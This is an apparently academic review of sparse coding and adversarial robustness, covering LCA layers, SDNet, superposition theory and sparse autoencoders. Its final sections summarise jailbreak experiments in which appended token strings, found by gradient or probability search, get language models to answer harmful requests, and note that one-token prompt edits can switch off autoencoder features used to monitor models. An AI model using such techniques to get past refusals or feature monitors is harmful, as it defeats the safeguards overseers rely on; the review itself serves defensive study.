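The standard attack succeeded against the LCA layer without being adapted to it, whereas k-winners-take-all required an adapted attack. The black-box attack did less damage than the standard one. Because the LCA's outputs change continuously, its gradients remain useful to an attacker, so the layer did not appear more robust than it was.

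*LCANets* also reports that combining the LCA front end with adversarial training made networks significantly more robust to both corruptions and attacks than adversarial training alone. Tests of this combination included ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10. MeanSparse showed the same pattern.

The follow-up *LCANets++* (2023) placed LCA layers at several depths of an audio classifier. It reports accuracy under two white-box attacks, the one-step fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. The columns give the perturbation size.

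| Network | Attack | 0 | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | One step | 86.6% | 43.9% | 19.6% | 10.8% | 1.7% |
| | Iterative | 86.6% | 38.2% | 14.7% | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| One LCA layer | One step | 93.9% | 26.1% | 12.3% | 9.2% | 6.2% |
| | Iterative | 93.9% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Several LCA layers | One step | 95.0% | 67.9% | 41.8% | 41.7% | 41.4% |
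| | Iterative | 95.0% | 58.8% | 58.5% | 57.9% | 56.7% |

The network with one LCA layer was more accurate than the ordinary network on clean sound but far less accurate under the iterative attack. At the smallest perturbation, its accuracy was 2.8%, compared with 38.2% for the ordinary network. This agrees with the image results and with the calculation showing that overlapping atoms can amplify a perturbation.

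The results for networks with several LCA layers show two of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed. The one-step attack lowered accuracy more than the iterative one at sizes of 0.016 and above, and accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 56.7% when the permitted perturbation size tripled. The long chain of computation through several LCA layers is a likely cause of the masking. *LCANets++* describes these networks as more robust, but the one-step result shows that their true accuracy at size 0.03 is at most 41.4%, and an attack fitted to the network would probably lower it much further.

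### A layer that solves a Lasso problem

LCA layers need many passes to settle, and most of the networks above are small. In *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2022) aimed for a sparse-coding layer that could replace any convolution in a modern network with little extra computation. Given an input x, the layer returns the code that minimises the Lasso objective for a convolutional dictionary, whose entries are the layer's trainable weights. After every training step, the method rescales each atom to unit length.

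The layer computes the code with two iterations of FISTA, an accelerated form of iterative soft thresholding. The iterations consist of ordinary convolutions and thresholds, so standard software can differentiate through them and train the dictionary on the classification loss, together with the rest of the network. FISTA is faster than the plain algorithm because it carries momentum from one iteration to the next, but the momentum is zero until the third iteration. Two iterations starting from zero are therefore the same as two iterations of plain iterative soft thresholding.

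Two passes generally do not come close to solving the problem. In the running example, they left all three atoms active. In the trained network, 52% of the layer's outputs on CIFAR-10 were exactly zero, which is sparser than an ordinary convolution but not very sparse. Dai and colleagues motivate the layer with the stable-recovery theorem of Papyan and colleagues, but that theorem does not cover such approximate codes, so it guarantees nothing about the layer.

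What the layer does achieve is normal performance. The main network, SDNet-18, is a ResNet-18 with its first convolution replaced.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ResNet-18 | Accuracy, SDNet-18 | Training speed, ResNet-18 | Training speed, SDNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.54% | 95.20% | 1,600 images/s | 1,500 images/s |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.82% | 78.31% | 1,600 images/s | 1,500 images/s |
| ImageNet | 68.98% | 69.47% | 2,100 images/s | 1,800 images/s |

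An earlier sparse-coding network by Sun and colleagues was about as accurate but trained on ImageNet at only 51 images per second, because it solved a separate problem for every image patch. Replacing all of ResNet-18's convolutions with sparse-coding layers barely changed its ImageNet accuracy (69.37%) but cut the speed to 490 images per second and more than tripled memory use. These results refute the old objection that sparse coding works only on toy problems.

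### Raising the penalty under random noise

Unlike an ordinary convolution, the layer has a penalty λ, which is 0.1 during training but which users can change afterwards. Suppose that noise shifts each atom's match with the input by up to 0.3. A threshold of 0.1 lets much of this through as false activity, while a threshold of 0.5 blocks it but also shrinks the true coefficients and removes the small ones. Raising λ for noisier inputs is consistent with the recovery theorem, which sets λ in proportion to the size of the noise.

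The amount of noise in new images is usually unknown, so Dai and colleagues estimate it from the residual, the part of the input that the code fails to reconstruct:

1. They add noise of a known type to the training images at several strengths.
2. For each strength, they record the average residual at λ = 0.1 and find the λ that gives the highest accuracy.
3. They fit a straight line that predicts the best λ from the residual.
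4. They run the test images once at λ = 0.1, measure the residual, read λ off the line and classify the images again.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise at the weakest, middle and strongest of five levels.

| | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.43% | 34.86% | 23.45% |
| SDNet-18, λ = 0.1 | 81.78% | 43.86% | 27.92% |
| SDNet-18, λ reset | 84.76% | 61.38% | 48.84% |
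| Value of λ after the reset | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

At the strongest level, the layer added 4.5 points and the reset another 21. The gains were smaller on the version of ImageNet with added noise, where average accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 22.73% for the ResNet to 24.98% with the layer and 29.16% with the reset as well. Computing the code more exactly, with eight iterations instead of two, raised accuracy with the reset to 30.91%.

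The method requires knowing the type of noise, because the fitted line differs between types. It also assumes that all the test images are about equally noisy, since it sets one λ from their average residual. The ResNet received no such information, and training it on noisy images would be the obvious way to use the same knowledge. The reset helped least with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, raising average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 54.13% to 57.48%. The gain was probably small because the Lasso penalises squared errors and, unlike the face classifier of Wright and colleagues, has no separate term for badly corrupted pixels.

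Newer work on competition between units also tests only random damage. *ConwayNet* (2026) uses a different inhibition rule, inspired by the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to their neighbours. Adding a bright patch of 10 × 10 pixels at a random place in an MNIST image changed 17.0% of correct predictions in the network with inhibition and 21.3% in a plain one. Under random noise, a small fully connected network with inhibition was more robust than its plain counterpart on three of four datasets. But only the plain network kept becoming more robust with further training, so the comparison depends on when training stops.

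### The same reset under attack

Dai and colleagues also tested SDNet-18 against projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10:

| | ℓ∞ size 8/255 | ℓ2 size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.01% | 29.47% |
| SDNet-18, λ = 0.1 | 0.11% | 29.95% |
| SDNet-18, λ tuned | 35.18% | 62.80% |

They conclude that tuning λ drastically improves robustness. However, they computed the perturbations on the network with λ = 0.1 and changed λ afterwards, so the last row measures a transfer attack between two versions of one network. An attacker who knew about the tuning would compute the perturbation at the new value of λ. The middle row is the white-box result, because the attacker and the defender used the same network. In that test, the layer gave almost no protection. A higher threshold removes the weak matches between random noise and many atoms, but it doesn't remove a perturbation aimed at the atoms that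 stay active.

An adaptive test of the tuned network would be easy to run, because the layer uses two fixed passes instead of an open-ended optimisation loop, and soft thresholding has usable gradients. That test could confirm or refute the 35.18% figure, and the LCANet results give reason to expect that most of it would disappear.

### Transformers and private training data

CRATE, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to transformers. Each layer has an attention step followed by a single pass of soft thresholding with a learned dictionary. Its designers call it a white-box transformer, meaning that every operation has a mathematical interpretation; the term is unrelated to white-box attacks. A single pass produces a result further from a Lasso code than SDNet's two passes do, so the stability theorems support CRATE even less. Sparse activations alone would not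 make it robust either, as ordinary vision transformers show.

Dibbo and colleagues (2024) used sparse-coding layers for a different kind of robustness, the privacy of training data, in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Sparse Coding Architectures*. A model inversion attack tries to reconstruct the images a network was trained on, such as people's faces, from its outputs or internal activations. A sparse code drops detail that the classifier does not need, so the attacker has less information for reconstructing the images. Dibbo and colleagues reported poorer reconstructions than with other defences, at similar classification accuracy. The attack does not perturb any input, and a network that resists it may still misclassify an image after a tiny change.

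For adversarial perturbations, the comparison with adversarially trained networks in *LCANets* comes closest to RobustBench's standard, and the sparse layer alone performed poorly in it. Adding the layer to adversarial training improved robustness, which is more promising, but the networks were ResNet18-sized, far smaller than the top models on RobustBench. Testing a network as large as those models with AutoAttack and an attack tailored to the layer would show whether the gain persists.

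## Mixed features as a cause of adversarial examples

Some researchers trace the fragility of ordinary networks to how they represent sparse data. On this account, each input contains only a few features, but a network's units respond to mixtures of many features. An attacker can then disturb a unit strongly by changing many features slightly.

### A small mixture in every neuron

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proves a version of this claim for a two-layer ReLU network. The inputs follow the model x = Dz plus noise, where D has n perpendicular atoms in n dimensions. About k coefficients in z are non-zero, where k is less than √n, and each has an absolute value between 1/√k and 1. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the coefficients, with about equal weights.

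For example, let n = 10,000 and k = 25, let every non-zero coefficient be 0.2 or −0.2, and let the label weights be 1 or −1. The input then has length 1, and the weighted sum is typically about 1 in absolute value. If a linear classifier computes this sum directly, an attacker can shift it by 1 with a perturbation of length 0.01, which changes all 10,000 coefficients by 0.0001 each. A classifier that first sets coefficients below 0.1 in absolute value to zero removes nearly all of these changes. Only the 25 active coefficients then affect the sum, so a perturbation of length 0.01 shifts it by at most 0.05.

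A ReLU network with negative biases can apply such a threshold. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that ordinary training finds a network that classifies clean inputs almost perfectly but is not robust. Many of its neurons each learn one atom dⱼ, plus a little of all the others. Up to constant factors, the weights of such a neuron are

dⱼ + (k/n) × (the sum of all other atoms, each multiplied by its label weight).

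They call the second part a dense mixture. In the example, k/n is 0.0025. A clean input contains only 25 atoms, and their positive and negative contributions partly cancel, so the mixture changes the neuron's response by about 0.0025. A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over all 10,000 atoms with signs that match the mixture's, changes the response by 0.025, which is ten times as much even though the perturbation is a tenth as long as the input. Because the mixtures in different neurons point in nearly the same direction, these effects add up in the network's output.

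The mixture comes from gradient descent. Each step moves a neuron's weights towards whatever correlates with the label, and the weighted sum of all atoms always correlates slightly with the label. The mixture has almost no effect on clean inputs, so clean training does not remove it. Overfitting is not the cause, since the proof also covers unlimited training data.

Adversarial training does remove it. This training changes the ordinarily trained network's weights by only a small fraction, which tends to zero as n grows. The new network classifies nearly all inputs correctly under any ℓ2 perturbation up to slightly less than 1/√k in length, even if training used only a one-step gradient attack. The ordinarily trained network fails on nearly all inputs at some perturbation sizes within this range. The harmful direction depends on the data and not on the network's random starting weights, which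 would explain why attacks transfer between separately trained networks. The theorems describe the limit of large n and leave out constants, so they do not predict a perturbation size for any real network.

Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for signs of this process in networks trained on CIFAR-10. An ordinarily trained ResNet-34 had 0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. Adversarial training reached 45.7% accuracy under these attacks when it started from random weights and 46.0% when it started from the ordinarily trained weights, so the features learned in ordinary training at least did not hinder it.

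In another experiment, they fixed the early layers of a ResNet-34 at robust weights, trained the remaining layers normally and then adversarially, and compared the neurons after each stage. Most neurons' weights stayed closely aligned, although accuracy under an ℓ2 attack rose from 0% to more than 42%. They stopped adversarial training once the network matched the accuracy of an earlier robust network, because longer training might have changed individual neurons much more. The experiment therefore shows that small changes to the weights can be enough to produce this gain in robustness, but not that adversarial training always changes them so little.

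They then used the Lasso to reconstruct 100 images from the networks' learned filters. Filters from adversarially trained networks gave sparser reconstructions than those from ordinary ones. Perturbations that fooled ordinary networks needed denser codes over the robust filters than perturbations that fooled robust networks. This fits the theory, but the perturbations against robust networks also looked more like real images, and an image-like pattern would have a sparser code even if mixed features weren't what made ordinary networks fragile. Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that natural images have structure beyond sparsity, so the harmful part of a feature may not simply be dense.

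### More features than dimensions

Allen-Zhu and Li chose perpendicular atoms to make clear that the mixture does not come from overlap between features. Superposition is a different source of mixing. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. This works well as long as few features are active at once.

The simplest case with three directions places them in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

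f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The inner product of any two of the three feature directions is −0.5. Suppose the layer adds up the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Suppose also that the network reads a feature back by taking the inner product of this sum with the feature's direction and applying a ReLU. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the layer holds (1, 0). The three inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. The network therefore recovers this feature without error, even though it stores three features in two dimensions.

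If an attacker raises the second and third features by 0.2 each, the layer holds (0.8, 0). The reading for the first feature falls to 0.8, although its true strength is still 1. The attacker changes this reading the most, for a given perturbation length, by changing the three strengths in the proportion 1 : −0.5 : −0.5. The reading then changes by √(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 1.22 times the length of the perturbation. The factor would be 1 if the three feature directions were perpendicular.

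The factor grows with the number of features. If m unit-length directions form a tight frame in n dimensions, meaning that they cover the space evenly, the factor is √(m/n). For 10,000 features in 100 dimensions, it is 10, although two features typically overlap by only about 0.1. Nearly all of the change comes from the small contributions of thousands of other features. Each reading is thus one feature plus a dense mixture of the rest, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's neurons, but here the mixture results from storing more features than there are dimensions, and removing it requires storing fewer features or adding dimensions.

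This amplification occurs only if the attacker perturbs the features before the layer compresses them. A perturbation of length ε added directly to the compressed layer would change no reading by more than ε, however much the directions overlapped. To exploit superposition in an image classifier, the attacker therefore has to find a small change to the pixels that changes many features at once.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks of this kind and found evidence linking superposition to adversarial examples. They calculated the most damaging perturbation for each output, then took the worst of these. The networks learn negative biases that suppress weak interference on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can coordinate enough small changes for the interference to overcome the biases.

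### Changing superposition in small networks

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argued that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and possibly the main one. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often features were active, from always to one time in ten. Rarer features interfere less often, so the network can store more of them. When they repeated the attack of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability correlated with the number of features stored per dimension at about 0.99.

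Gorton and Lewis used a different attack for their main results. It adds a little noise and then takes one gradient step to increase the reconstruction error, with a perturbation 10% as long as a typical input. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip, which they could not explain, where features formed opposite pairs that each shared one dimension. Making features rarer also changes the test inputs, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should bias the results against their hypothesis, because when fewer features are active, fewer ReLUs pass a perturbation on.

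Another experiment tested whether training for robustness reduces the mixing of features. Toy networks trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs became more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. Ordinary networks had about twice as much average interference between features as robust ones.

This test is less conclusive than it looks, because the measure of features per dimension is based on the sum of squared weights. If adversarial training made every weight 10% smaller, the measure would fall by 19% even if the network stored every feature in the same arrangement. Smaller weights would also make the output less sensitive to changes in the input. Some robust networks were more robust than expected from their level of superposition, and Gorton and Lewis suggest that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

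*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that, in precisely controlled synthetic settings, superposition is enough to create vulnerability and the arrangement of the features predicts the pattern of the attack. Networks with similar training can arrive at similar arrangements, which offers another explanation for why attacks transfer between models. The paper reports that the findings also hold in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10.

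Superposition may be enough to make a network fragile, but it is not necessary. Allen-Zhu and Li analysed networks with more neurons than the data have features. The features are also perpendicular to one another, yet ordinary training still leaves the networks fragile.

### Reading robust and ordinary image classifiers

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a dictionary for another network's activations and rewrite them as sparse codes. They applied these to four ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, one normally and three adversarially, against ℓ2 perturbations of length 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders kept only the k largest coefficients for each activation vector, with k set to 8, 16 or 32.

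For each k, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks with less error. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because fewer and less crowded features are easier to describe with a fixed number of atoms. They say they have no other hypothesis for the lower error.

Adversarial training may leave activations that vary mainly along a few directions. If 95% of the variance lay in eight perpendicular directions, eight atoms could reconstruct most of each vector whether or not the remaining features overlapped. Gorton and Lewis rescaled the activations to equal mean and variance, but this does not remove correlations between units. Principal component analysis of the same activations would help separate the two explanations, because it measures how concentrated the variance is without looking for sparse features.

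They also counted how many autoencoder features were active on clean and attacked images, using 100,000 images for each condition:

| Part of the network | Clean | One-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

One would expect the jump in stage 4 under the iterative attack if the attack used interference at each layer to activate additional features at the next. But an autoencoder trained on clean images may also need more atoms to represent any unfamiliar activation. A control with random noise of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

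Gorton and Lewis admit that their indirect measures may miss part of what happens in real networks and that adversarial examples may have several causes. They changed the robustness of ResNet18 and observed a measure of superposition, but they had no way to change superposition itself. Their results for real networks therefore cannot show whether superposition causes any of the fragility, or how much.

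### When adversarial training adds features

If superposition causes fragility, adversarial training should reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction and found that adversarial training sometimes increased its measure of superposition.

They also start from a sparse autoencoder. For each of its features they add up the activations over many inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives a list of shares pᵢ. The number of effective features is

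F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

the exponential of the Shannon entropy. Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, F is about 2.6, because rarely used features count for less. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, and values above 1 mean that the layer represents more effective features than it has neurons. In toy networks with known features, this estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed directly from the weights.

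Bereska and colleagues then trained networks of different sizes against projected gradient descent. The direction of the effect depended on the task, the size of the network and the layer:

| Setting | Change in effective features |
|---|---|
| Two classes, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST | Increase, up to double |
| Ten classes, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST | Decrease, by up to 60% |
| One hidden layer, 8 units or filters | Decrease |
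| One hidden layer, 512 units or 64 filters | Increase, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Decrease, by up to 50% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | Increase, up to fourfold |
| ResNet-18 at a quarter of the width, late layers | No increase |

They interpret this as two regimes, in which a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks and a network that is small for its task drops features. Some results don't fit this pattern. With three classes, mild adversarial training often increased the number of effective features and stronger training reduced it. Fully connected networks sometimes had fewer effective features with two classes than with three.

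The two regimes might reconcile these findings with those of Gorton and Lewis. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a ResNet18 has much less spare capacity there than on CIFAR-10, and Bereska and colleagues would predict a reduction. But Gorton and Lewis measured how well a fixed number of atoms could reconstruct the activations, while Bereska and colleagues measured how evenly a network uses its features.

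F depends only on the shares, not on the angles between feature directions. Two perpendicular features do not interfere with each other, yet F rises from about 1.4 when their shares are 0.9 and 0.1 to 2 when their shares are equal. An increase in effective features under adversarial training therefore does not prove that interference increased. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F for comparisons rather than as a literal count, and note that F depends on the quality of the autoencoder.

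Their results refute the prediction that adversarial training always reduces the number of effective features. Superposition could still be one cause of fragility, because a network might gain more robustness from its additional features than it loses through the extra interference.

### Features with a single meaning

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared mixed features with monosemantic ones, which each respond to a single concept. They trained a ResNet-18 without labels by contrastive learning, which gives altered copies of the same image similar representations and different images dissimilar ones. To get features with clearer meanings, they either applied a sparse autoencoder to the trained network or required non-negative outputs during contrastive training, which makes most outputs zero and most units specific to one class.

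They then trained a linear classifier on each set of features, after replacing some of the training labels with random wrong ones. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Data | Wrong training labels | Mixed features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 54.5% | 54.4% | 52.8% |
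| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 35.7% | 39.1% | 44.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

Even when 90% of the labels are wrong, the correct label is still the most common one for each class, because the wrong labels are spread over 99 other classes. The features with clearer meanings apparently made it easier for the classifier to find this weak signal.

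Both methods also improved accuracy when Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the test images, and the gain grew with the noise. To test learning from few examples, they retrained the whole network on part of the labelled data. With 10% of the data, keeping the features non-negative raised validation accuracy by 3.9 points and lowered training accuracy, a sign of less overfitting.

In a toy model with 40 features and 20 dimensions, mixed features gave better accuracy than single-meaning features on clean data but worse accuracy with noisy labels or inputs. However, the single-meaning version stored only 20 features, discarding half of the information.

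Their main experiments did not include an adversarial attack. Sparse activations may also limit how closely a classifier can fit wrong labels, whatever the individual features mean. As with the sparser transformers of Li and colleagues, gains against wrong labels and random noise are not evidence of robustness to attack.

### Separating cause from correlation

Experiments with adversarial training cannot show whether superposition makes real networks fragile. Adversarial training changes the weights, the features and often the clean accuracy at once, so a drop in superposition could be a cause of robustness, a consequence of it or a side effect of the training. A causal test has to change superposition directly, without adversarial training, and then measure robustness. Bereska and colleagues propose doing this through the architecture, such as with activation functions that encourage each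 neuron to represent one feature.

A fair comparison of networks with more and less interference would match their training data, clean accuracy and overall weight size. It would also use an attack adapted to the new activation function, because a change that makes most units inactive can mask gradients. If superposition is the main cause, attacks should need clearly larger perturbations to fool the networks with less interference. If the dense mixtures described by Allen-Zhu and Li matter more, giving every feature its own dimension should help little until adversarial training removes the mixtures.

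The networks of Zhang and colleagues would allow an easy first test. Their ordinary and non-negative versions have almost the same clean accuracy on ImageNet-100, and neither had adversarial training. Attacking both with full knowledge of their features would show whether the advantage under random noise extends to perturbations that an attacker chooses.

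## Sparse autoencoders inserted into trained models

Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to estimate superposition, but a developer can also insert one into a model by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Later layers then receive only information that has passed through a sparse code. Whether this protects the model depends partly on how stable those codes are.

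### A dictionary for activations

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary for the activation vectors of one layer in a trained model. Here x is such a vector, not the text or image that the model received. A language model produces one vector per layer for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The autoencoder works in two steps:

encoder: z = σ(W(x − b) + c)

decoder: x̂ = Dz + b

The matrix W has one row of weights per atom, and b and c are learned constants. The encoder gives each atom a score, and the function σ sets some of the scores to zero. σ can be a ReLU, a top-k rule like the one in k-winners-take-all, or a JumpReLU, which keeps a score unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that atom and otherwise returns zero.

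With a ReLU, training adjusts all the weights by gradient descent to minimise

‖x − x̂‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁.

The top-k rule needs no penalty, because k already limits the number of non-zeros. After training, researchers look at which texts activate each atom and try to label it, for example with a topic. They call the atoms features.

A ReLU encoder performs the same single thresholding pass as an ordinary network layer if W = Dᵀ, b = 0 and all entries of c are the same negative number. Bereska and colleagues set W = Dᵀ, but many autoencoders learn W separately from D.

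K-SVD has a similar objective, but it runs a pursuit on every example in every round. An autoencoder computes each code in one pass and updates the encoder and dictionary together on small batches, so it can learn from far more data. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) trained dictionaries of 4,096 atoms on the 768-dimensional activations of a small language model, Pythia-160M, using 512 million tokens.

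### What a single pass gives up

An encoder made of one linear map and a non-linearity is fast, but it cannot recover all codes with up to k non-zeros when k is at least 2. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved this in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, even for dictionaries that satisfy conditions under which exact recovery is possible. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap.

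The running example shows the problem in a simple case, where every input is a positive multiple of one atom. Basis pursuit always finds the right atom, but no ReLU encoder can. To give the input a·d₃ the coefficient a for every positive a, the third atom's score must be linear in the input, with no constant term. For the coefficient to be zero on multiples of d₁ and d₂, that score must be zero or negative on both. But d₃ = 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, so the score would be zero or negative on d₃ as well. Keeping only the largest score solves this case, because it compares the atoms with one another.

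The stability theorems for sparse codes assume a pursuit, so they do not apply to a one-pass encoder. Replacing the encoder with an exact pursuit would not be enough to make them apply. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, Welch's bound puts the coherence at 0.033 or more, and the basis-pursuit theorem then allows at most ten active atoms, while Nelson and colleagues used 40. They also cite a finding that trained dictionaries often contain an atom d and another close to −d, because the usual encoders allow only positive coefficients. A dictionary with such a pair has a coherence near 1.

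One remedy is to use a pursuit algorithm as the autoencoder's encoder. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) did this with matching pursuit in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. On MNIST digits, their autoencoder reconstructed images better than four one-pass designs with the same number of active atoms. The atoms in its dictionary were more similar to each other than those in the other designs, but the atoms it combined for any one image were less similar. This should limit amplification as long as the same atoms are selected, though the selection can still change, as in any greedy pursuit.

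*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead adds a penalty on squared coefficients, with weight λ₂, to the objective. It proves that the best code then moves at most 1/(2√(2λ₂)) times as far as the activation vector. While the set of active atoms stays fixed, a direction that these atoms stretch by a factor s contributes s/(s² + 2λ₂) to the movement of the code, which is largest at s = √(2λ₂). With λ₂ = 0.02, the code moves at most 2.5 times as far as the activation vector, even if some atoms are nearly parallel. The guarantee applies to the exact minimiser, which an encoder only approximates.

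### How far the codes move

A ReLU encoder is stable in the limited sense that its code changes by at most the spectral norm of W times the change in x. If W = Dᵀ and 4,096 atoms cover 768 dimensions evenly, that norm is √(4,096/768), or about 2.3. The top-k rule and JumpReLU have no such bound, because a coefficient jumps when its score crosses the cutoff.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured these jumps in public autoencoders for two small Pythia models. Li removed one active feature at one layer and recorded how the code at the next layer changed. With top-k autoencoders, the set of active features changed in 74% to 89% of cases. Weakening the feature by only a tenth still changed the set in 19% to 25% of cases.

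When a removal changed the set of active features, the features that entered or left the code accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the coefficients, on average. With a ReLU autoencoder, at least one feature switched on or off in 69% of cases, but these features accounted for only 5% of the change. The selection rule therefore causes most of the change. The removals were interventions inside the model, not attacks, so they show how the codes respond to ordinary changes.

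In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker could change a sparse autoencoder's code by editing the prompt. They used autoencoders for Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B, all with JumpReLU or top-k selection. The attacker could replace or add one token in a prompt that was typically 5 to 30 tokens long. The attack used gradients to propose replacements, ran the model on them and kept the one that changed the code most. The researchers then measured what share of the most active features the original and changed prompts had in common.

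One token was enough to reduce this overlap to roughly 20% to 30%. In another test, the attacker tried to imitate the code of an unrelated text and nearly doubled the overlap with it. When the attacker aimed at single features, it could switch more than 60% of those selected on or off. In the tests that only switched features off, it succeeded with about 90%. The attack consistently failed to switch on the features with the lowest scores, probably because many of them never activate for any input.

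Even harmless edits changed the codes. Replacing a word with a synonym produced codes that overlapped with the originals by 66% to 73%, although it did not switch any of the individually selected features on or off.

To find out whether the model or the autoencoder was responsible, the team trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read one broad property of each prompt, such as whether a request was harmful, from the model's own activations. The attack made the probes miss the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. The team concluded that the attacks do not substantially alter the model's internal representations.

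The probes support a narrower conclusion, because a linear probe measures the activation vector along one direction, and the vector may have moved far in others. One token is also a large part of a short prompt, and replacing it arbitrarily can change the meaning. Separating the encoder's instability from the model's would require comparing the distance between the two activation vectors with the distance between their codes.

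The overlap measure also gives a feature that barely passes the cutoff the same weight as the strongest one. If one atom replaces another that is nearly parallel to it, the overlap falls but the reconstruction hardly changes. These limitations of the measure don't help someone who monitors a model by watching particular features, because whoever writes the prompt can often switch those features off.

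Retraining the autoencoder also changes the codes. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of top-k autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, matched their atoms and compared which ones were active for the same input. On Pythia-160M, about 40% of the atoms active in either autoencoder were active in both.

They then allowed negative coefficients, penalised overlap between atoms likely to be active together, and gave the encoder five passes instead of one. On artificial data with a known dictionary, agreement rose from 11% to almost 100%. On Pythia-160M it fell slightly, to 38%, although the reconstruction improved. Running orthogonal matching pursuit on the original dictionaries gave 35%, so the one-pass encoder was not the main obstacle on that model. This instability appears on retraining, as in Xu and colleagues' result on sparse learning algorithms. An attacker who changes only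 the input cannot exploit it directly, but it does make a feature's label less trustworthy.

### Replacing a layer's activations

An unstable code may still be useful as a defence, because the later layers receive the reconstruction and not the code. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted public autoencoders into six language models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They placed one autoencoder in a middle layer of each model, passed only its reconstruction to the later layers and left the model's weights unchanged.

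They tested the models against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Both of their main attacks add a string of tokens to a harmful request. One finds the string using the model's gradients, and the other using its output probabilities. The attacker had full access to the model, including the autoencoder.

The median success rate across the six models fell from 55.0% to 19.05% for the gradient-based attack and from 19.35% to 9.7% for the search-based one. The paper's text describes these as adaptive attacks, computed on the model under test, but a figure caption describes the same numbers as transfer from the undefended models. The results for individual models support the text. For the search-based attack, the medians of the adaptive results match the published figures exactly. For the gradient-based attack, the adaptive medians are 53.2%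 and 20.0%, close to the published figures, whereas the median for transferred attacks is 13.9%.

The table gives the success rates behind the gradient-based result. A plain request is the harmful request with nothing added.

| Model | Undefended, plain request | Undefended, adaptive attack | Defended, plain request | Defended, transferred attack | Defended, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
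| Gemma 2B | 13.8% | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 9B | 29.6% | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 52.8% | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| LLaMA 8B | 18.8% | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| LLaMA 70B | 21.6% | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6% | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

On both defended LLaMA models, the adaptive attack did worse than the plain request, and on Mistral it did no better. An attacker can always send the plain request, so the low success rates of the adaptive attack on these three models reflect its failure rather than the models' resistance. If the attacker uses whichever of the three methods works best on each defended model, the median success rate is 25%. That is still less than half of the 53% for the undefended models, but a better attack could succeed more often.

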